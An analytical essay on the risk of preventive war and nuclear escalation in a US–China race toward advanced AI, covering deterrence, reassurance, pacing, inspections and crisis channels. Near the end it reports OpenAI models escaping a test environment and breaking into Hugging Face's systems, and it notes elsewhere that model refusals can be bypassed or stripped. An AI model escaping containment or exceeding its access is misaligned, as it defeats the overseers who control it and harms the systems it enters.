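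Critics also fear that poor intelligence would lead to premature sabotage, and the observation problems that AI Frontiers describes worsen this danger. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that any race to superintelligence creates this danger, with or without MAIM. They suggest that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing a rival's best models. Abandoning MAIM wouldn't remove the fear, but a government that had publicly promised to sabotage dangerous projects might find it harder to wait when the evidence was unclear. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes relying on mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war.

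MAIM would also do little about the drone build-up in the invented example, which doesn't depend on superintelligence.

### What makes a preventive attack more likely

The fullest assessment of the odds comes from two RAND researchers, Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They apply a framework of four variables to three scenarios for an attack over AGI. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, lists the variables, each of which affects the choice between attacking and waiting:

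- **The expected shift in power.** A large, rapid and lasting shift gives the threatened state more reason to act.
- **How well an attack would work.** The four-case test assumed that a war would settle the dispute, but a strike might only delay the rival.
- **What an attack would cost.** This includes the rival's retaliation and the risk of a wider war.
- **Whether conflict seems inevitable.** A government has more reason to act if it expects the stronger rival to attack it or make extreme demands.

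Burdette and Demelash conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. War is most likely if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting reward for whoever develops it first. If AI spreads slowly through economies and armed forces, a government that is behind can hope to catch up.

Like the earlier working paper, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI* finds that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one. This may be because a state that already has AGI knows what the technology can do and may have better weapons. An analyst who watches only the state that is behind could therefore miss the more likely attacker. In the invented example, the rising state might bomb its rival's laboratories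 to protect a new lead.

According to the report, as quoted by Clark, leaders might gamble on war if they believed four things at once: the shift would be decisive and irreversible, it would leave them at the mercy of enemies committed to their destruction, force could prevent it, and the attack would not escalate to a general war. If a government had an independent 30% chance of forming each belief, it would have less than a 1% chance of holding all four. In practice, the beliefs may reinforce one another, because a frightened leader may overestimate both the danger and the chance that a strike would succeed.

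### A more pessimistic view

Katzke and Futerman emphasise the danger of war much more. *The Manhattan Trap* starts from the assumptions that people use to justify a race, namely that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this. If both are true, a rival has good reason to see an American project as a threat to its existence and might risk a limited attack to stop it.

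They see only three ways for the United States to race without a significant risk of great-power war, and doubt all of them. Its rivals might not understand what superintelligence could do, but then the United States would have little reason to race against them. The United States might hide its progress, but a project that large would be hard to conceal. Or China might not attack because it thought it had a good enough chance of winning the race, but that would require a dangerously close race with no time to spare for safety.

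Their conclusion is less bleak than this suggests, because they think both countries would prefer that neither built superintelligence. They call the situation a trust dilemma. In their illustration, each state gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state should then hold back if it sees more than about an 11% chance that the other will do the same. The threshold is low because they assume that even winning the race would be far worse than mutual restraint, and a confident government might reject that assumption.

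Katzke and Futerman ask what would follow if leaders held certain beliefs, while Burdette and Demelash also ask how likely the dangerous conditions are. Both analyses imply that a sudden, widely shared belief in a decisive AI advantage would raise the risk of war, so public claims about AI's military power are part of the evidence analysts should watch.

*The Manhattan Trap* cites a game about a race to advanced AI in which the states that were behind regularly entered direct military conflict. This is weak evidence of how often governments would attack, because players don't have to live with the consequences of a war.

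*How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability* (Swaine, 2026) describes a simulated crisis in which the American team meant to show restraint, but the Chinese team thought the Americans were preparing to fight. If the threatened state moved its aircraft away from exposed bases to protect them from drones, the rising state might likewise think an attack was coming.

### Four paths to nuclear use

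Published nuclear doctrines give some idea of when a government might use nuclear weapons. Russia's 2020 doctrine allowed a nuclear response to a conventional attack that threatened the existence of the state. The November 2024 revision requires only a "critical threat" to the sovereignty or territorial integrity of Russia or Belarus. China has promised since 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first under any circumstances, though *The Manhattan Trap* notes that its recent nuclear build-up has made some observers doubt the pledge.

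#### To halt a conventional defeat

During the Cold War, NATO was prepared to use nuclear weapons first if it could not stop a Soviet invasion by other means. The threatened state might do the same if drone swarms had defeated its army and its rival's forces were advancing on the capital. It could begin by using a single weapon, to show that it would risk a larger nuclear war rather than surrender.

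Russia's revised doctrine would allow nuclear first use in this situation, while China's pledge rules it out. Drones might make a limited nuclear strike less useful, because an attacker could launch them from many scattered places. The best remaining targets might be factories and command centres deep inside the rising state, and a nuclear attack on those would be much more likely to bring nuclear retaliation.

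#### To use weapons before losing them

A government might fire its nuclear weapons because it expected a disarming first strike. This would make a nuclear war certain in order to avoid a worse one that might never come. Suppose the harm to the threatened state is 5 if it fires first, 6 if it waits and the rival strikes, and 0 if it waits and no strike comes. Firing first is then the better choice only if the government puts the chance of a strike above about 83%.

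Even when the odds of losing its weapons are much lower, a state may be afraid enough to make dangerous decisions, such as moving launchers or giving commanders more freedom. Russia's doctrine also allows nuclear use after an attack on critical sites if their loss would disrupt its nuclear response. This could include a conventional drone attack on a command centre. China's pledge not to use nuclear weapons first contains no such exception, but Chinese experts have debated whether it should hold after a conventional attack on the country's nuclear forces.

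#### By escalation from a limited strike

Suppose the threatened state bombs a data centre and intends to stop there. Suppose also that there is a 50% chance that the rising state responds by attacking air bases, a 40% chance that this leads to a wider war, and a 15% chance that the wider war becomes nuclear. The bombing would then carry a 3% risk of nuclear war, even if no one planned one at the start.

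The middle steps of escalation are especially hard to judge. The same satellites and communications networks may serve both conventional and nuclear forces, so an attack meant to blind a drone defence could look like the start of a disarming strike. Doctrine does little to help an attacker predict the response. Under Russia's doctrine, an attack on a commercial data centre is not an obvious trigger for nuclear use, but Russia might see it differently if the centre also supported military command.

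#### By false alarm

Launching on warning and delegating launch authority both make a mistaken launch more likely. If each serious false alarm had a 1% chance of causing a launch, the risk over a crisis with ten such alarms would be almost 10%.

Russia's doctrine also allows nuclear use in response to a massive drone attack across its border. Operators might have only minutes to judge whether the drones were heading for oil depots or missile bases. But the doctrine does not commit Russia to a nuclear response, and Ukraine has sent many large waves of drones into Russia since November 2024 without triggering one.

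Frightened people who act on ambiguous warnings could start a nuclear war with the systems they already have, even if no computer controls the weapons. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that AI itself will not start one soon.

### Why a threatened government might still hold back

The best reason to doubt that fear of AI would lead to an open preventive strike is that a nuclear-armed rival can retaliate within an hour, while the shift the attacker fears may be years away and may never come. CNAS (2026) argues that even a country that built AGI would not automatically dominate others, because it would still have to turn the technology into wealth, power and influence, and could fail.

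The earlier test can show how much nuclear risk a government should accept. In the fast-shift case, waiting was worth 0.1 to the threatened state if the shift came and 0.46 if the balance stayed the same, so stopping the shift is worth 0.36. Suppose the state has ruled out a full-scale war but is considering a limited strike. The strike itself would subtract 0.05 from the state's payoff, and a nuclear war would subtract 5, as before.

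| What the state expects after the shift | Chance the shift is real | Chance the strike would stop it | Highest nuclear risk worth accepting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard bargaining | 100% | 100% | 6.2% |
| Hard bargaining | 50% | 50% | 0.8% |
| Loss of independence | 100% | 100% | 24% |
| Loss of independence | 50% | 50% | 5.3% |

The last two rows assume that the state would lose its independence and could not fight for it later, so waiting is worth −0.8 if the shift comes. With the 3% risk from the data-centre example, a government unsure about both the shift and the strike should hold back if it expected hard bargaining, but might attack if it expected to lose its independence.

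These limits depend heavily on how bad a government thinks nuclear war would be. If it rated the harm ten times higher, at 50, every limit would be ten times lower, and a 3% risk would deter an attack in all four cases. Most governments of nuclear powers would probably rate the harm closer to 50, since a nuclear war could destroy the state they were trying to save.

Secret sabotage is much harder to deter. If it causes a loss of 0.01 and carries a 0.1% risk of a nuclear war that causes a loss of 5, the expected loss is only 0.015. Even a government that expected hard bargaining could justify sabotage if it saw a 50% chance that the shift was real and a 10% chance that sabotage would stop it. But sabotage that only delays a programme is likely to be repeated. Thirty operations, each with a 0.1% risk of nuclear war, would carry a combined risk of about 3%, the same as the single strike on the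 data centre.

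## Choosing measures that make an attack less likely

Governments can reduce the danger at any step that leads from an AI programme to an attack. A state can take some measures alone, while others need its rival's agreement.

| Link in the chain | Measure | What it costs | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI speeds up research | Slow AI development | Delayed benefits, perhaps a lost lead | One state carries on, or uses existing models to design weapons |
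| New forces can win battles | Give the threatened state shelters, jammers and cheap interceptors | Money and factory time | The rising state adapts faster |
| The lead reaches nuclear forces | Make those forces harder to destroy, and limit missile defence | More military spending, or less protection | A new way to find submarines, or a state that leaves the treaty |
| The rival fears for its survival | Make promises that are costly to break, and allow inspections | Freedom of action and some secrets | Promises weaken as power grows, and inspectors miss hidden sites |
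| The rival attacks | Spread out AI sites, keep people in control of nuclear launch, and set up crisis channels | Duplicate facilities and slower reactions | The preparations look like preparations for war |

### Promises that a rival might believe

Patell and Guest use "restraint" for a policy under which the United States would not threaten other countries' survival, even if AI made it easy to do so. Restraint could make an attack less likely even if the rival weren't certain that the policy would last. In case 4 of the earlier test, the threatened state expected subjugation and did better by attacking. If the rising state instead promised to demand no more than the disputed territory, waiting would become the better choice once the threatened state saw more than about a 56% chance that the promise would be kept, assuming it could still fight later, or more than about 78% if it could not.

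A promise that costs nothing is weak evidence, because a government planning conquest would make it too. Patell and Guest therefore examine four kinds of cost that could make a promise more believable:

| Kind of cost | When the government pays | Example | Would it restrain an aggressive government? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | Only if it breaks the promise | Damage to its reputation after a public pledge | Only if the penalty is at least as large as the gain from domination |
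| Sunk | Now, whatever it does later | Research on making AI models obey their rules | No |
| Instalment | Later, whatever it does | Continuing to fund that research | No |
| Reducible | Now, but it recovers the money by keeping the promise | A deposit held by another country | Only if the deposit is large enough |

Sunk and instalment costs fail to show that a government is peaceful, because an aggressive government gains even more from avoiding a preventive attack and would accept them too. Tied hands fail if the penalty for breaking the pledge is too small. If domination were worth 50 to an aggressive government and the penalty were 10, it could make the pledge, wait until it was strong enough, and gain 40 by breaking it.

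A fast shift in power makes this worse, because the penalty has to deter the state after it has become much stronger. Foreign governments may have little left to threaten it with, and a deposit that is enormous today might be trivial once AI has made the state's economy ten times larger. Patell and Guest suggest the deposit could grow with the economy, or consist of things AI can't make more plentiful, such as prized historical artefacts.

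Changes of government weaken promises too. In the earlier example, researching and building a new drone fleet took about 6.3 years, longer than an American presidential term. A rival might trust the president who made the promise and still fear the next one. It might also expect power to change the aims of whoever held it. Regular diplomacy helps a little, because it gives the rival fresh evidence about what the current leaders want.

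Patell and Guest think several modest measures together might be enough. The United States could appoint officials with a record of restraint, write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that define how its AI models should behave, and give Congress more control over a first strike. The legal wording would matter because an attack by AI-designed weapons might involve no troops and end in a day, whereas a 2014 bill on war powers covered combat by members of the armed forces lasting more than a week. New rules for AI-derived weapons could also backfire by leading a rival to think such weapons were close.

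### Giving up the ability to attack

A foreclosure guarantee is an action that makes a later attack very difficult or impossible. It would reassure a rival completely if the rival were sure it worked. For example, a state might build only AI models that cannot design decisive weapons or that refuse to.

Patell and Guest see serious problems with this. Users can often get models to do things their developers forbid, and anyone with a copy of the model can cheaply remove its refusals. A model that is good at ordinary science might still invent something with military uses or help build a successor without the restriction. The rival would also have to check every model it knew about and satisfy itself that there were no secret ones.

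They also describe weapons with built-in limits. One kind fires only after an enemy attack, but it has to detect whether an attack has happened, and either side could try to fool it. Another kind switches off outside a permitted area, which only requires tracking its location. If the rising state's drones stopped working beyond its border, they could defend the country but not invade its neighbour.

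The threatened state would need proof that nobody could remove the limit with a software update. It would also need to know that nearly all the drones had it. If 10% of a fleet of 1.6 million lacked the limit, the rising state would have 160,000 drones free to attack, more than it started with.

Another proposal is for the United States to keep many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely. The host could seize or destroy the chips if the United States broke its promise. If the United States had a decisive advantage, it might try to take the chips back by force, but it would have to attack the host and its main target at the same time. Patell and Guest call these ideas speculative and think the United States is very unlikely to accept them today.

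### Making a strike less worthwhile

Reassurance makes waiting look better than striking. Other measures can make a strike cost more or make it less likely to work.

The threat of retaliation makes attacking more dangerous for the attacker, but Mueller notes in the volume by Kreps and colleagues that it may not deter a state that is already losing the race. Making an attack less likely to succeed doesn't have this weakness.

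Suppose a limited strike carries a 3% risk of nuclear war, as in the data-centre example, and the threatened state is sure that the shift in power is coming. If the state expects hard bargaining after the shift, a strike is worthwhile only if it has more than about a 56% chance of stopping the shift. If the state expects to lose its independence, a 16% chance is enough.

Suppose an attacker has an 80% chance of destroying any one AI site, and the programme can continue from a single surviving site. With three sites, the attacker has a 51% chance of stopping the programme, which is low enough to deter a government that expected hard bargaining. It would take nine sites to deter one that expected to lose its independence. Resilience therefore works best against a moderately worried rival, and a terrified one would need reassurance as well.

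*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes a national strategy of resilience, not a plan to win the race to AGI or slow it down. The United States would make its AI industry harder to disrupt and develop ways to counter a rival's fast-changing AI-enabled weapons. The aim is to avoid disaster on the way to AGI, however its development unfolds, and to keep as many options as possible open afterwards.

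AGI Rideout draws on what stabilised the nuclear rivalry of the Cold War. A nuclear force that can ride out an attack gives its owner less reason to fire early and its enemy less reason to strike. The strategy's practical advantage is that it doesn't depend on trusting the rival or predicting how powerful AI will become. But it costs money, and a leader whose AI programme nobody could stop might frighten its rivals more, and they might then attack before the protection was finished.

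In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr proposes combining resilience with formal American and Chinese commitments not to attack each other's AI progress. He accepts that the two countries trust each other too little for such promises to solve the problem alone. He notes that neither could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. This limit protects a national AI industry better than it protects one crucial project in a few buildings. Mazarr assumes that superintelligence would arrive gradually and unevenly, and he concedes that a single dramatic threshold could change leaders' calculations.

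### Slowing AI development

Pacing AI development would give rivals and safety researchers more time to respond. On 28 July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

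The AI developers did not ask anyone to slow down yet. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, they argued that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone.

In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out a more detailed plan that would require leading American developers to assess risks and admit outside evaluators. According to *AI* (Parekh, 2026), testers could block training as well as releases, and developers could not proceed with models above certain capability thresholds without matching progress in safety. Developers would also have to wait, at first for perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much more capable model to improve the next one.

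Anthropic has begun with a voluntary 14-day wait. It also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, which Amodei called "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

Critics disagree about what is wrong with the plan:

- Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, thinks it is far too weak. Over six generations of models, a 14-day wait adds up to 84 days. He wants companies to stop, even if their competitors don't.
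- Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, responding to Amodei's first essay in September, questioned whether the industry should regulate itself and noted that Anthropic was winning the race.

*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes an unenthusiastic response to Amodei's proposals outside Anthropic. But *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all asked for strict limits on the same day.

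The plan is also limited in how much it could slow a shift in the balance of power. Six waits of 60 to 90 days would add about 12 to 18 months, but only to research that improves AI. A weapons laboratory could use each new model immediately, unless another rule prevented it. Even limiting AI to speeding up thinking fivefold instead of tenfold would delay the ten-year drone programme by only about seven months, and it would not slow factories already building an existing drone. Pacing is therefore most useful against the fear of a sudden leap to superintelligence.

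The effect of a slowdown also depends on who slows down. According to Parekh, Amodei estimates that the American lead over China is rarely more than six to twelve months. If American companies waited 90 days between models and Chinese companies did not, that lead would be gone after two to four generations. Losing it might reduce China's reason to attack, but it might also give the United States more reason to worry.

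Amodei wants to coordinate with China on safety while keeping export controls, and says authoritarian states must not build AI first. A Chinese official could reasonably conclude that this plan would slow the race without giving China a chance to catch up.

### Inspections and limits on weapons

Inspections could reduce fears that rest on bad information. In the earlier example, a data centre with 100,000 chips might have been doing as much weapons research as 10,000 ordinary chips or as many as 270,000. If inspectors could confirm that weapons research used only 10% of the chips, the upper figure would fall to 30,000. The remaining uncertainty comes from algorithms, which a state would be reluctant to show to a rival.

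Inspectors would also have to rule out secret data centres. Patell and Guest think this might require tracking large amounts of computing power across a whole country. Chips with built-in limits could help, but they might take several years, according to developers of the idea. Neither method would easily distinguish a civilian engineering project from a military one, because both projects might simulate the same motor.

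Limits on hardware are easier to check. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited the United States and the Soviet Union to two missile-defence sites each, with no more than 100 interceptors per site. It helped preserve deterrence by keeping both sides' defences small.

A modern version could cap interceptors in orbit. At the ratio in the CBO's design, 1,000 interceptor satellites could stop only one missile at a time. Other states could count the satellites from the ground, though they might not know which ones carried interceptors. But the cap would leave the United States with little space-based protection against a small North Korean attack, and defending against such an attack is one of the main reasons for building the system. Limiting radar satellites that track mobile launchers would be harder still, because the same satellites can map floods and follow ships.

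The most serious objection to all such treaties is that the leading state gives up more than its rival. Suppose the leading state values its satellite advantage at 6 and expects to lose 50 in a war. A treaty that gives up that advantage is worthwhile only if it cuts the chance of war by more than 12 percentage points. If the state puts the whole risk of war at 5%, it should refuse, because no treaty could reduce the risk by that much.

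This objection has some historical support. In 1972 neither superpower expected its missile defences to work well against the other, so both gave up little by accepting limits on them. The United States left the treaty in 2002, when it wanted to build defences the treaty prohibited.

A leading state might still sign an agreement if it expected its advantage to last only a few years, or if it feared dangers shared by both states. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models the race as a series of games and finds that adding risks such as misuse and loss of control to the games could create conditions for cooperation. But leading states would have to believe in those risks, and many may not.

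### Keeping nuclear weapons under control

A state that is confident of its nuclear deterrent has less to fear from a rival's drones. Making weapons harder to find is usually a better way to gain that confidence than building more of them. If a first strike has a 99% chance of destroying each of 300 warheads, three survive on average. Doubling the arsenal raises the average to six. Keeping 300 warheads but cutting the attacker's chance to 90%, perhaps with quieter submarines or better decoys, raises it to 30. Such improvements take years and a lot of money, and a new sensor could undo them.

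Survivable forces also make it easier to leave launch decisions to people. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement doesn't provide for inspections or keep AI out of the systems that warn of an attack. An officer with three minutes to decide and only a computer's assessment to go on might approve whatever the computer recommends. A rule that a person must decide would be more useful if governments also gave that person independent information and more time.

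Some states may resist such a rule because they fear that an attack could kill everyone with authority to retaliate. Britain's sealed letters to its submarine commanders offer an alternative to automatic launch, but they work only if the submarines survive.

Crisis communication can prevent some mistakes at low cost. In the earlier example, ten serious false alarms, each with a 1% chance of causing a launch, created an almost 10% risk of a launch. If officials could clear up eight of them by telephone, the risk would fall to about 2%. A hotline doesn't help if nobody answers or if the other government expects to be lied to.

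### Where US–China talks stand

The United States and China took a step towards such communication in September 2026, during Xi's state visit to Washington. They agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November, and to set up a channel for AI-related incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). The White House called it the "Super Intelligence" dialogue, using Trump's preferred term for AI in general, while China's State Council kept to "AI", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

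The channel could be valuable if an AI system did damage that looked like a deliberate attack. In July, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an American company. If similar models had broken into a Chinese power company, American officials would have needed a quick way to explain what had happened, and Chinese officials would have needed a reason to believe them.

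The announced terms include no weapons limits and no inspections of computing. In November, Trump rejected global regulation of AI while Xi called for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). By early December, there seemed to be no public account of whether the November round had taken place.

### Measures that work against each other

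Inspections that reassure a rival can also help it choose targets. The location of a large data centre is rarely secret, but inspectors might learn which of a dozen sites matters most, or which cable an attacker could cut to shut it down. Nuclear arms control offers a partial solution. Under the New START treaty, which expired in February 2026, American inspectors could check mobile missiles at Russian bases without following the launchers on patrol. For AI, inspectors might similarly confirm how many chips a state was using without learning where it kept copies of its best models.

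Protective measures can look like preparations for war. If the rising state buries its data centres and the threatened state moves its aircraft into shelters, each may think the other expects to fight soon. Shelters built over several years and announced in advance are much less alarming than aircraft that disappear from their usual bases during a crisis. Similarly, a state that always keeps some submarines at sea doesn't have to send them out suddenly.

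Resilience also conflicts with deterrence by sabotage, which requires each state's AI projects to remain vulnerable. A government that wants to threaten its rival's projects while protecting its own will find it hard to persuade the rival to accept this.

Agreements may come too late for the fastest shifts. The talks that produced the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty took about two and a half years, but the rising state could match its rival's million drones in 20 months. If negotiations began only when the build-up became obvious, the threatened state would have to rely on shelters, a secure nuclear force and whatever crisis channels already existed.
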